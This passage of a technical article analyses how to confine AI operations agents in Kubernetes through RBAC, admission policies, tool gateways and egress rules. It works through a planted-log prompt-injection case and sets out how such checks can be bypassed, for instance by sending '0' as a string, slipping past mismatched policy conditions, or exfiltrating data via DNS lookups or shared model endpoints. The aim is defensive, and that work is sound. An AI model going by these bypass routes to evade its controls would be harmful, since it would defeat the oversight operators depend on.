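| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Tokens for other service accounts |
| `patch` on a namespace | Changes to labels that pod security and network rules may depend on |

The table shows that limiting an agent to `get`, `list` and `watch` doesn't make it harmless. Those verbs are enough to read Secrets, which may contain credentials for accounts that can make changes. On `nodes/proxy`, `get` alone is enough to run commands. An operations agent could realistically be given that permission, because monitoring software has commonly needed it to collect data from nodes. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that version 1.36 made narrower permissions for this purpose generally available, so a new agent shouldn't need `nodes/proxy`.

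The built-in roles need the same scrutiny. `view` excludes Secrets because they can contain service account credentials. `edit` allows reading Secrets and running pods under any service account in the namespace, which is more access than an agent needs if it only restarts workloads.

To prevent privilege escalation, the Kubernetes API server rejects a new role if it contains permissions that its author lacks, unless the author has `escalate`. It applies a similar check to bindings, but it makes no such comparison when someone creates or edits a pod. An agent that cannot change roles can therefore still gain permissions by running a pod under a service account with more permissions than its own. An administrator who reviews only the agent's rights over roles and bindings will miss this.

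### One service account per agent

Two agents that share a service account each get all the permissions that either one needs. If the checkout agent shares an account with an agent that cleans up old Jobs, a planted log entry in checkout could lead the checkout agent to delete Jobs. The `default` account is worse, because Kubernetes creates one in every namespace and assigns it to any pod that doesn't specify another. Permissions that an administrator grants to it for an agent therefore also go to unrelated programs.

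According to Kubernetes, giving each application its own account is the most secure option but takes more work to administer. Podala Narasimha would also give each class of tool server its own account. This matters because the agent often doesn't call the API server itself. If an MCP server makes the request with its own credentials, RBAC checks the MCP server's account, so a server that works for ten agents needs the permissions of all ten. He also wants companies to set permissions by task instead of by product. A general-purpose troubleshooting agent would then have read access while it investigates a checkout problem, and would get permission to restart only for a task that involves restarting.

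Separate accounts also make the audit log more useful. The log records in chronological order what each account did. If three agents share an account, an engineer has to use other evidence to work out which one restarted the checkout application.

An administrator can check the agent's permissions without running the agent. The command `kubectl auth can-i` asks the API server whether it would authorize a request, and the option `--as` asks on behalf of another account. After the company adds the `patch` rule, the results look like this:

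```
AGENT=system:serviceaccount:agents:checkout-agent

kubectl auth can-i get pods --subresource=log -n production --as $AGENT
yes
kubectl auth can-i list secrets -n production --as $AGENT
no
kubectl auth can-i patch deployments/checkout -n production --as $AGENT
yes
```

The permission tests that should return "no" are the important ones, because a missing permission shows up when the agent fails, but an extra one may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. It makes sense to run these tests on a schedule as well as at setup, since group bindings and new add-ons can give an agent more permissions without changing its own Role.

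The third answer is correct but incomplete, because the command checks only the attributes that the authorizer receives. It can't show whether the agent may restart checkout but not change its image, or what an admission policy would reject. To test that, an administrator has to send actual patches, ideally to a copy of checkout in a test cluster.

In a conference talk, Käldström and Hausler recommend rakkess for listing what an account can reach and kubectl-who-can for finding everyone who can reach a sensitive resource. They also present audit2rbac, which derives the rules a program needs from its recorded activity. audit2rbac suits an ordinary program better than an agent, because an agent's requests differ from one incident to the next. A Role based on one quiet week will probably block something the agent needs during an outage. If the recorded week includes a successful prompt injection,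 the Role will also allow the attacker's requests. An engineer should therefore treat the tool's output as a draft.

### Whether roles are the wrong basis for governing agents

In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) argues that systems like RBAC can't govern agents because they determine who may act, not whether a particular action should go ahead. Faramesh, which Fatmi's own company develops, is meant to make that second decision. It converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same thing look identical, and checks it against written policy and the current state of the system. It can then permit the action, refuse it or hold it for approval. The component that carries out actions accepts each one only if it comes with a signed permit for that exact action.

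The restart example supports Fatmi's diagnosis. RBAC can't distinguish a harmless patch from a dangerous one, and it can't take context into account. It treats the first restart of the night the same as the fifteenth in an hour, because its rules don't track how often or when an action occurs. It also can't check whether an alert is open.

Faramesh can take such things into account if they are part of the state it evaluates. But like RBAC, it doesn't evaluate the purpose of a request. Fatmi explicitly puts the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope, because judging it would make the system less predictable. If a false log entry leads the agent to conclude that checkout needs a restart, the request looks the same as a justified one, and both systems may well allow it.

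Kubernetes admission control already examines each change to a cluster just before the server stores it, whether the change comes from an agent or a person. Changes to a cluster therefore don't need a new layer for this kind of check, although Fatmi writes that no shared mechanism exists for authorizing agents' actions at the moment of execution. Faramesh also aims to cover email, billing and databases, where Kubernetes' admission policies have no effect.

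Faramesh also depends on the permissions it is supposed to improve on. Its guarantee requires that no action can avoid the check. In one of Fatmi's tests, 10,000 direct calls to a tool all failed, but the component receiving them had been built to require a permit. Kubernetes' API server has no such requirement by default. If the agent has a token that allows it to patch checkout, it can send the patch straight to the server and skip Faramesh. To prevent this, the company has to use RBAC to deny the agent's own account that permission. Even with no deliberate bypass attempts, only 99.93% of execution attempts on a single workstation met the requirement. By Fatmi's definition, the other 0.07% ran without a valid permit. He attributes them to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced.

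RBAC sets the upper limit on what an account may do through the API server. The server runs admission only on requests that authorization has already allowed, and a gateway in front of the server can't make it accept a request that RBAC denies, so every other check can only reduce what the account may do. The limit matters most when another control fails. If a mistake disables the admission policy for an hour, an agent with administrator rights can delete the whole shop. Under the rules above, the agent can still do serious damage by changing checkout's template, but it can't delete a Deployment directly. How far the damage spreads depends on which Secrets and service accounts share the namespace.

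## Policy engines that check what a change contains

RBAC can't let the checkout agent restart the service without also letting it change the image, because the permission doesn't depend on what the patch contains. A policy engine is software that checks a request against written rules and then allows it, denies it or, in some products, asks for approval. It can allow the restart and deny the image change.

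Companies run these checks in two places. An admission policy applies when the API server is about to store a change, and its rules can examine the object that would result. A tool gateway applies earlier, when the agent calls a tool, and its rules examine the tool's name and arguments. For a restart, an admission policy can compare the whole Deployment before and after the patch, while the gateway receives little more than this:

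```
tool:      k8s_rollout_restart
arguments: namespace = production, name = checkout
```

### Admission policies

Kubernetes has a built-in object for this, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. Administrators write its rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions and comparisons. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a rule can use `object` (the new version), `oldObject` (the existing version) and `request`, which includes the caller's username. For example, the rule `object.spec.replicas <= 5` limits a Deployment to five pods.

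A policy has no effect until an administrator creates a binding, which sets where the policy applies and what happens when a request breaks a rule. `Deny` rejects the request. `Warn` and `Audit` report the problem but let the change through. An administrator can use them to test a new rule on real traffic, but must then switch to `Deny` to enforce it.

Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper are separate programs that check changes through admission webhooks. The API server sends them each relevant change over the network and waits for an answer. If no answer comes, the webhook's configuration determines whether the server rejects the change (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Failing closed gives better protection against the agent but can make an outage worse. If Gatekeeper is down and its webhook covers Deployments, engineers can't repair a Deployment until somebody changes the webhook's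 configuration.

ValidatingAdmissionPolicy runs inside the API server, so it doesn't depend on a separate service that could fail. Its rules can still contain errors. For example, an administrator might write `object.replicas` instead of `object.spec.replicas`. Kubernetes accepts the policy and records a warning in its status, which may go unread. When a change arrives, the rule produces an error. The default setting, `failurePolicy: Fail`, then rejects the change, while `Ignore` lets it through.

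Neither setting helps if the policy never applies. Administrators can use match conditions to restrict a policy to certain callers, and the API server skips the policy if any condition is false, according to the Kubernetes documentation. If someone mistypes the service account name in a condition, such as `agent` instead of `agents`, the condition is false for every request, so the policy checks nothing and no error appears.

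An account with enough rights can also delete the policy. Ordinary admission policies can't prevent this, because Kubernetes exempts policies and their bindings from admission policies so that a bad rule can't lock everyone out. In May, Kubernetes announced an early-stage remedy, introduced in version 1.36. The API server loads policies from files on its own disk before it accepts any requests, and nobody can remove those policies through the API. They can also block the deletion of ordinary policies. Customers of managed Kubernetes services usually can't use this feature yet, because the provider controls that disk. The checkout agent has no permission to delete policies, so the feature mostly protects against administrators and badly configured accounts.

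### A rule that allows only the restart

The following policy compares the old and new versions of the Deployment and accepts the agent's change only if the restart timestamp is the sole difference that matters.

```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: checkout-agent-restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
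    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-checkout-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:agents:checkout-agent'
  variables:
  - name: before
    expression: "oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
  - name: after
    expression: "object.spec.template.metadata.?annotations.orValue({})"
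  validations:
  - message: "agent may not change what the pods run"
    expression: "object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec"
  - message: "agent may not change pod labels or finalizers"
    expression: >-
      object.spec.template.metadata.?labels == oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?labels &&
      object.spec.template.metadata.?finalizers == oldObject.spec.template.metadata.?finalizers
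  - message: "agent may not change Deployment settings"
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?replicas == oldObject.spec.?replicas &&
      object.spec.?strategy == oldObject.spec.?strategy &&
      object.spec.?paused == oldObject.spec.?paused &&
      object.spec.?minReadySeconds == oldObject.spec.?minReadySeconds &&
      object.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit == oldObject.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit &&
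      object.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds == oldObject.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds
  - message: "agent may not change Deployment metadata"
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?labels == oldObject.metadata.?labels &&
      object.metadata.?annotations == oldObject.metadata.?annotations &&
      object.metadata.?finalizers == oldObject.metadata.?finalizers &&
      object.metadata.?ownerReferences == oldObject.metadata.?ownerReferences
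  - message: "agent may only set the restart time"
    expression: >-
      variables.before.all(k, k in variables.after) &&
      variables.after.all(k, k == 'kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt' ?
      variables.after[k].matches('^[0-9TZ:+-]{20,25}$') :
      k in variables.before && variables.after[k] == variables.before[k])
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
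metadata:
  name: checkout-agent-restart-only
spec:
  policyName: checkout-agent-restart-only
  validationActions: ["Deny", "Audit"]
```

The question marks handle optional fields, so a field missing from both versions counts as equal. Without them, a missing field would cause an error and the server would refuse a harmless restart.

The first validation compares the entire pod specification, so one line covers the image, the command, the mounted Secrets, the service account and any field that a later Kubernetes version adds there. The policy has to list the Deployment's own settings individually, because the pod template is one of them and has to be allowed to change. This list has the weakness of a blocklist. If a later version introduces a setting, the agent can edit it until somebody adds it to the list. The list omits the selector, which Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change.

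Two metadata fields, `labels` and `ownerReferences`, can be dangerous to let an agent edit. Some policies use labels to grant exemptions. A sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation skips its image check for any Deployment with the label `exempt: "true"`, so an agent that can edit labels could turn that check off. Access to `ownerReferences` is worse, because Kubernetes automatically deletes an object if all the owners it lists are missing. An agent could give the checkout Deployment a nonexistent owner and have it deleted without sending a delete request.

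| Patch from the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| New restart time | Allowed |
| New restart time and a new image | Refused: the pod specification differs |
| `replicas: 0` | Refused: a Deployment setting differs |
| A nonexistent owner | Refused: the metadata differs |
| A sentence in place of the restart time | Refused: the value doesn't look like a timestamp |

Without the pattern in the last row, a hijacked agent could store instructions in the annotation for another agent to read later.

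An administrator should test this policy before relying on it, partly because the documentation contradicts itself. The 1.36 reference says that rules can't access any metadata except an object's name and the prefix for generated names. But the guide lists `object.metadata.labels` as a field that rules can access, and the sample policy in the May announcement also reads labels. If the reference were right, the policy would refuse every restart. The guide also warns that CEL ignores the order of elements when it compares certain lists. If checkout runs several setup containers in sequence, the administrator should test whether the policy would let the agent reorder them. The API server's dry-run option makes these tests easy because it processes a request without storing the result.

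The policy keeps the template constant, but the things the template refers to can still change. If the template names checkout's image by a tag such as `checkout:stable`, a restart can download whatever program now has that tag. Naming the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, prevents this.

An allowed restart may also do nothing. Grafana's *Managed workloads are not compatible with kubectl rollout restart* describes an operator (a controller for a specific product) that immediately removed the restart annotation from the Deployments it managed, which interrupted the rollout. An agent would get a success message while the old pods kept running, and may well try again. Argo Rollouts, an add-on for gradual releases, replaces Deployments with its own kind of object. According to its *Restarting Rollout Pods*, a restart evicts pods older than a given time instead of triggering an ordinary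 rollout, so a company that uses it needs a different rule.

### What a tool gateway can check

In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the gateway sends each call to a policy engine, along with the agent's and user's identities and the session details. He names two engines: Open Policy Agent (OPA), which uses the Rego language, and Cedar, a policy language with its own engine. A company that uses OPA at the gateway and Gatekeeper, its counterpart, at admission may still need two sets of rules.

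A gateway can control reads, which admission control can't. RBAC can limit the checkout agent to checkout's logs only if checkout has its own namespace. A gateway can enforce that limit without a separate namespace if the log tool takes a service name as an argument. The gateway allows the call only if the name is `checkout`, and the tool server then finds the matching pods.

The gateway's checks on arguments work only if the tool server uses those arguments as the policy expects. Podala Narasimha's Rego policy allows `prom_query`, which queries a metrics database, if the call's `namespace` argument is one of the agent's namespaces. But the query is a separate piece of text, so unless the tool server adds the namespace to it, an agent can pass an allowed namespace such as `production` and query metrics from any namespace. The policy also allows `k8s_get` without checking which kind of object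 the agent wants, so only the tool server's own permissions keep the call from returning Secrets.

Narrow tools make changes easier to check. A restart tool has no argument for an image, so the agent can't use it to request a different image. A general `k8s_patch` tool accepts any patch, and the gateway would have to determine the patch's effect without access to the existing Deployment.

| | Admission policy | Tool gateway |
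|---|---|---|
| What the rule can examine | Old and new object, operation, caller's account | Tool, arguments, agent, user, session |
| Reads | Not covered | Covered |
| Email, billing and other systems | Not covered | Covered if the agent reaches them through the gateway |
| What gets around it | Changes made under an account the rule doesn't match; deletion of the policy | Any direct connection to the API server |
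| When it is down | Built-in policies fail only with the API server; webhooks fail open or closed by configuration | The agent can't act, if it has no other route |

If the gateway is running but the policy engine isn't, the outcome in the last cell depends on what the gateway does when it gets no answer. Rego's default decision doesn't help, because it applies only when the engine can evaluate the request.

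### A published set of rules, tried on real requests

Podala Narasimha includes complete policy listings, so readers can work out what the policies would do with a particular request. This is useful because he didn't measure attack success, delay or cost, and reports no attempt by testers to break the design.

His admission policy forbids agents to delete Deployments, change anything in the control-plane and agent namespaces, or scale to zero. A scaling rule that covers only Deployments does not catch `kubectl scale`, because that command sends a small Scale object to `deployments/scale` instead of updating the Deployment. People often miss this. hikkart, in *Imperative "kubectl scale deploy busybox --replicas=15" command does NOT prevent scaling*, set a Gatekeeper limit of four replicas and found that a command to scale to 15 still worked. Red Hat engineers recorded the same problem with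 policies for groups of machines. Kyverno's *Restrict Scale* covers both routes, and KodeKloud shows the warning that Kyverno prints if a rule checks replicas but omits the scale route.

Podala Narasimha's policy includes the scale route, but its test may let a zero through:

```
request.operation == 'DELETE' || !has(object.spec.replicas)
  || object.spec.replicas > 0
```

The expression is true if `replicas` is missing. Kubernetes doesn't mark the field as required in its description of the Scale object, and software written in Go, such as Kubernetes, often omits an optional number when its value is zero. If the API server does that here, a request to scale to zero reaches the rule with no `replicas` field and passes. One dry-run request would show whether this happens. Changing the middle of the expression to require that the field be present and greater than zero would block the request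 in either case.

A more serious problem is that the policy applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace. In the same architecture, agents don't connect to the API server. They call tool servers, which run in another namespace and use their own accounts. Every normal request therefore arrives under a username that the match condition excludes, and the API server skips the policy. Podala Narasimha also suggests that an agent could impersonate the person who asked for the change, but the condition excludes that person's username too. His list of components says that policy bindings should match both agents and tools, but a binding can't widen a condition in the policy itself. As printed, the policy stops requests made directly with an agent's own token, for instance by an attacker who stole it, but doesn't check requests made through the tool servers.

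His gateway policy refuses anything that no rule allows. One rule covers three tools he classes as disruptive: `k8s_scale`, `k8s_rollout_restart` and `k8s_cordon`. It sends a call to a person for approval if no deny rule matches, the namespace is one of the agent's own, and the namespace's name starts with `prod-`.

Suppose an agent asks to scale a service to three replicas in `dev-payments`, one of its own namespaces. Nothing in the policy denies the request, but nothing allows it either:

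1. The rule for read-only tools doesn't list `k8s_scale`.
2. The rule for Git proposes changes through a different tool.
3. The rule for disruptive tools requires a namespace that starts with `prod-`.

The default decision applies, so the gateway refuses the call. Yet the paper's own table of autonomy levels makes such actions automatic in development and permits them in staging with a notification. The policy therefore lets an agent scale a service in production once a person approves, but not in development or staging.

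Default deny made this mistake harmless, but the obvious fix would let the agent disrupt production. An engineer might add a rule that allows disruptive tools without approval in any namespace that doesn't start with `prod-`. Checkout's namespace is `production`, so the rule would let the agent restart or scale down checkout without approval. The safe fix is a rule that lists the development namespaces by name and allows these tools without approval only there.

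There is a similar mismatch with `k8s_cordon`, which stops new pods from being placed on a node. Nodes don't belong to a namespace, so a correct call has no namespace argument, and the policy always refuses it. A call that includes a meaningless namespace, such as `prod-payments`, goes forward for approval.

### One planted log line against three checks

Podala Narasimha tests his design on an attacker who uses a log line to tell any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. The planning agent sees the line only as quoted data in the reader agent's summary. If the planner requests the change anyway, the gateway denies it. If the gateway is misconfigured, the admission policy rejects the request. He concludes that an attacker has to defeat three independent enforcement points.

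Quoting the text doesn't prevent the model from obeying it. The gateway rule matches the number 0 but not the string `"0"`, so if the agent sends the string and the tool server converts it to a number, only the human approver can still stop the call. The admission policy is relied on as a backup for a misconfigured gateway, but it doesn't run in this case because the request comes from the tool server's account, and checkout goes down.

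The attacker could also request one replica instead of zero. Both policies forbid only zero, so neither would block cutting checkout from four pods to one during the busiest hour of the day, and a person would have to notice the change. Two checks in different languages add little protection if the same author wrote both from the same idea of what an attack looks like.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of three checks misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in 0.05³ of cases, or one in 8,000. Now suppose that in a fraction *c* of attacks, a shared mistake defeats all three at once. The chance of total failure becomes

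*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.05³

With *c* at only 1%, that is about one in 100, and improving the individual checks hardly changes it.

Podala Narasimha proposes, as future work, switching off the layers above each check to confirm that the check blocks the harmful request on its own. Running this test on his admission policy, with requests sent through the tool server, would reveal the wrong account name on the first attempt.

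### Effects that controllers carry out

A rule matched to the agent's account also misses anything the agent causes another program to do. Kubernetes works mostly through controllers, so the agent has many ways to act indirectly.

| What the agent does | What follows | Who makes the final change |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a namespace | Everything in it disappears, including Deployments | Namespace controller |
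| Lowers the maximum in an autoscaler, an object that adjusts a service's size to its load | The service shrinks | Autoscaler controller |
| Gives a Deployment a nonexistent owner | The Deployment disappears | Garbage collector |
| Merges a change in Git | The cluster takes on the new configuration | Argo CD or Flux, the programs that apply it |

Podala Narasimha's admission policy stops none of these, even when an agent uses its own account. The policy covers only Deployments and StatefulSets (a similar object for applications such as databases), so it doesn't check requests about namespaces and autoscalers. The owner change is an update that neither deletes nor scales anything, and the controllers' requests arrive under other usernames.

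A policy engine can be one of those programs. Kyverno's sample policy *Scale Deployment to Zero* watches for pods that have restarted more than once and scales their Deployment to zero so that engineers can investigate. In a cluster with this policy, anyone who can repeatedly crash a checkout pod, perhaps with a malformed order, can take the whole service down. A rule against agents scaling to zero doesn't apply, because Kyverno makes the change under its own service account. Since version 1.10, Kyverno has by default ignored requests from nodes, which report pod restarts, so an administrator has to change that setting before the policy can work.

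The checkout agent can't use most of these routes because RBAC gives it no rights over namespaces, autoscalers or Git. It could try to change the owner reference, which is part of the Deployment it is allowed to patch, but the restart policy above blocks that. Listing every indirect route isn't feasible for an agent with broader permissions, because each installed product may add a controller.

A company can instead protect the service itself with an admission policy that applies to every caller, such as one that requires checkout to have at least three replicas. This would stop the agent, the autoscaler and Kyverno from reducing it below three, but it would also stop an engineer who needs to shut checkout down because someone is stealing card numbers. A similar rule against deletion would leave a namespace stuck partway through removal. So these rules suit the few conditions that should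 nearly always hold, and people need a documented way to lift them in an emergency.

### Writing rules and keeping them correct

The restart policy takes about 50 lines to permit one action on one kind of object. A rollback would need another rule, which would be harder to write because the new template has to match an earlier release that isn't in the request. Each Kubernetes upgrade may add fields, and each new tool adds arguments. Podala Narasimha lists policy drift among the risks his design leaves open, because somebody has to test that many policies spread over several tools still agree.

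Shared rules are also too coarse for an agent with varied work. It may need to scale a service in one incident and only read logs in the next, and a permanent policy has to allow both. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a language model to write a separate policy for each task. Like a gateway, it checks tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Progent permits a call only if at least one allow rule matches it and no forbid rule does.

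The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent works, the model may propose updates. At that point it may have read planted text, so Progent doesn't trust the proposal. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent applies a policy update automatically if it only narrows the agent's permissions. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, including one that replaces an existing permission with a new one. Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. In effect, the solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.

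Suppose the current policy lets the agent scale checkout to between three and six pods. A proposal to change the range to four to six would narrow the policy. If the proposed range is two to six, the solver finds a call that the old policy refused, scaling to two replicas, so the update has to wait for approval. The solver's answer is the same even if the model that proposed the update has been hijacked. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

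This would help with hand-written rules too. If a company ran the comparison on every edit to its gateway policy, the careless fix for development namespaces would show up as an expansion that covers `production`. But the solver only compares what the policies allow, so it would not flag a policy that was too broad from the start.

The guarantee is less secure for an operations agent than for the office assistants, banking agents and travel planners that Shi and colleagues tested. The researchers assume that the user's request is harmless, but a cluster agent often starts from an alert. Alerts can include error messages that contain a customer's text, so instructions planted in that text might shape the first policy. The support employee who asks for the payment key isn't a harmless user either. A company could avoid both problems by using a fixed starting policy for each type of alert.

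Progent lets people write generic policies by hand for restrictions that should hold in every task, and it evaluates these before the model's policy. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the generic policy allows alone, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. When no rule in the generic policy matches a call, Progent passes the call to the model's policy, which may allow it. Only an explicit ban in the generic policy is final. The generic policy therefore works as a blocklist, and a company that forgets to forbid reading Secrets leaves that decision to the model's policy.

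## Default deny on the network

A tool gateway or an admission policy checks only the requests that reach it, but the agent's process also has an ordinary network connection. A hijacked agent, or a script it wrote, could use that connection to send customers' addresses to an outside server without calling a tool. Kubernetes restricts such traffic with NetworkPolicy objects.

Unlike RBAC permissions, network access is open by default. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can connect to any other pod and any outside address until a NetworkPolicy selects it for egress (traffic leaving the pod). It can then open only the connections that some policy allows. Ingress (traffic entering the pod) has separate rules. Further policies can only add allowed connections, as RBAC bindings only add permissions, and a NetworkPolicy cannot contain a deny rule. Both the sender's egress rules and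 the receiver's ingress rules must allow a connection between two pods.

### A policy for the checkout agent

The first policy below selects every pod in the `agents` namespace and allows no traffic in either direction. The second gives the checkout agent two exceptions.

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: deny-everything, namespace: agents}
spec:
  podSelector: {}
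  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: checkout-agent-egress, namespace: agents}
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: checkout-agent}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
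    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: tool-gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
```

The first exception allows DNS lookups, which turn names into addresses. A policy that denies all egress also blocks these lookups, so without the exception the agent couldn't find the gateway. The second exception allows connections to the gateway. Replies on an allowed connection pass automatically, so the agent needs an ingress rule only if something else, such as an alerting system, has to open a connection to the agent.

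In the DNS rule, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` belong to the same list entry, so a destination has to match both. Kubernetes also accepts the rule with a hyphen in front of `podSelector`, but the hyphen splits the selectors into two entries, and the rule then allows port 53 on every pod in `kube-system`.

A NetworkPolicy can only add to the traffic that other policies allow, so anyone who can create one in `agents` can open the agent's egress. The agent's Role doesn't grant that permission, and its tool servers' accounts shouldn't have it either.

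### Names instead of addresses

The agent also needs to reach its model, but a NetworkPolicy can identify a destination outside the cluster only by IP address, and large online services change their addresses often. When the model's address changes, the agent loses access to it, perhaps in the middle of an incident, and the old address, which the policy still allows, may later go to another customer of the same cloud. Allowing the cloud's whole address range keeps the model reachable but lets the agent connect to thousands of other customers' servers. *Layer 3 Policies*, part of the documentation for Cilium, a network plugin that connects pods and enforces these policies, recommends address rules only as a last resort.

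Cilium and the large cloud providers offer rules based on names instead. AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode* describes how they work on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service:

1. The agent looks up a name, such as `api.model.example`.
2. A proxy intercepts the lookup and compares the name with the policy's list.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy forwards the lookup to the cluster's DNS service. The system stores the addresses in the reply, along with their expiry times.
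4. A filter on the pod's connection allows traffic to those addresses until they expire.

A name-based rule still compares IP addresses in its last step, so it can't separate two sites that share one. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* warns that allowing `compute.googleapis.com` also lets a pod reach Google's other cloud APIs, because they share an address range. Podala Narasimha's example policy for GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes, allows one host of Google's model service, and he describes the result as egress limited to the model endpoint. If Google's warning applies to that host, the policy also opens Google's storage service, where an attacker can rent space. A company on GKE would need something like VPC Service Controls, a separate Google product which his paper mentions and which limits where data can go even with valid credentials.

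His comparison of providers also needs two corrections. He gives GKE's limit as 50 addresses per name, but Google applies that limit to a whole policy, so the names in it share the 50. The quota for a single hostname is 100. He also writes that network policies on EKS can't filter by name, but AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced that feature last December, though only for machines that EKS launches in its Auto Mode. His figure for AKS, Microsoft's service, is about right, but it isn't a hard cap. Microsoft warns that pods with name-based rules may slow down above 1,000 requests per second. This is unlikely to affect an operations agent, since a complex investigation in InfoQ's account makes 15 to 30 model calls.

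| | Where name-based rules work | Lookups of unlisted names | Documented limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GKE | Clusters that use Google's Dataplane V2 | Allowed | 50 addresses per policy, 100 per hostname |
| AKS | Clusters that use Azure's Cilium-based networking, with a paid add-on | Checked against the policy | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second |
| EKS | Machines launched by Auto Mode | Blocked | No effect on other machines in the same cluster |

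The EKS limit matters most in a mixed cluster, where the company has to make sure the agent's pod runs only on Auto Mode machines. On EKS, a name-based policy and an ordinary NetworkPolicy can also corrupt each other's rules if they have the same name and namespace, and Kubernetes accepts both without an error.

### An agent with no route to the API server

The policy above doesn't list the API server, so the agent can't connect to it. Podala Narasimha's architecture works this way on purpose. To restart checkout, the agent calls the gateway, the gateway passes the approved call to a tool server, and only the tool server connects to the API server.

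Denying network traffic by default limits the damage from mistakes in permissions. Suppose an old binding for all service accounts lets the agent's account delete Deployments. An agent that can reach the API server can use that right immediately. Without a route to the server, the agent can't use that right from inside its pod, and it can't use any other token it finds in a log.

It also makes the gateway's rules binding, since an agent with a usable token and a direct route could ignore them.

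It is hard to allow access to the API server safely. According to Red Hat, a network policy on OpenShift can't identify the API server by its namespace, because the traffic goes to node addresses. The administrator therefore has to allow port 6443 without naming a destination. An agent that goes through a gateway doesn't need this loose rule, but its tool server does.

Permissions still matter, because someone who copies a token out of the pod can use it from any machine that can reach the API server. The tool server can reach the API server and has permissions there, so its account needs permissions as narrow as the agent's would have been. Its namespace also needs a default-deny policy for incoming traffic, with an exception only for the gateway. Without that policy, any pod in the cluster could use the tool server to restart checkout, unless the tool server authenticates its callers.

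Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, even if a network policy blocks it. In clusters that a company runs itself, the API server usually runs on one of the nodes. If Kubernetes places the agent's pod on that node, the agent can reach the API server despite the policies, so administrators should keep agents off those nodes.

### What can leave through an allowed destination

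A DNS lookup can carry data out of the cluster even if the agent never connects to an attacker's server. Whoever owns a domain controls the server that answers lookups for names under it. If the agent looks up a name made of a customer's postcode followed by the attacker's domain, the cluster's DNS service forwards the lookup and the attacker's server receives the postcode.

Podala Narasimha's example policy for Cilium leaves this open, because it lets the agent look up any name and restricts only the connections that follow. GKE's name-based policies don't restrict lookups either. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting agents to trusted DNS resolvers. That isn't enough here, since the checkout agent already uses only the cluster's own resolver, which forwards questions about domains it doesn't know. The lookups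 need a list of names too. In a Cilium policy, the two rules would look like this:

```
egress:
- toEndpoints:
  - matchLabels:
      k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
      k8s-app: kube-dns
  toPorts:
  - ports: [{port: "53", protocol: ANY}]
    rules:
      dns:
      - matchName: "gateway.tool-gateway.svc.cluster.local"
      - matchName: "api.model.example"
- toFQDNs:
  - matchName: "api.model.example"
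  toPorts:
  - ports: [{port: "443", protocol: TCP}]
```

The first rule has to replace the port 53 exception in the earlier policy. Allowances are cumulative, so keeping the old exception could leave every lookup open. Strict lists can also break harmless lookups. Microsoft warns that programs in containers based on Alpine Linux may fail to resolve names unless the policy includes extra patterns for the suffixes they try.

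More data can leave through the model's endpoint, because it receives everything the agent reads, including any customer data in checkout's logs. Podala Narasimha lists this as a remaining risk and relies on contracts with the provider and on removing sensitive values before the agent sees them. Red Hat suggests running the model inside the cluster, which removes the outside destination, but the company then has to pay for the hardware and can't use models whose developers don't release the weights.

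An attacker might also be able to use the model provider's endpoint to steal data. The endpoint serves all the provider's customers, so a hijacked process could sign in with the attacker's account and upload the data there. The connection would use the same hostname, address and port as a legitimate call. If the agent reaches the model through the gateway instead, the gateway can attach the company's key and reject any other, and the agent's own network policy no longer needs to allow an outside destination.

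Any allowed site that accepts uploads from the public has the same weakness. AWS advises customers to allow exact names, such as `s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`, rather than `*.amazonaws.com`. The advice is sound, but the name in its example serves Amazon's storage for a whole region, and an attacker can store files there too. Code-hosting sites and chat services carry the same risk. Whoever maintains the list should check whether a stranger could collect data at each name on it.

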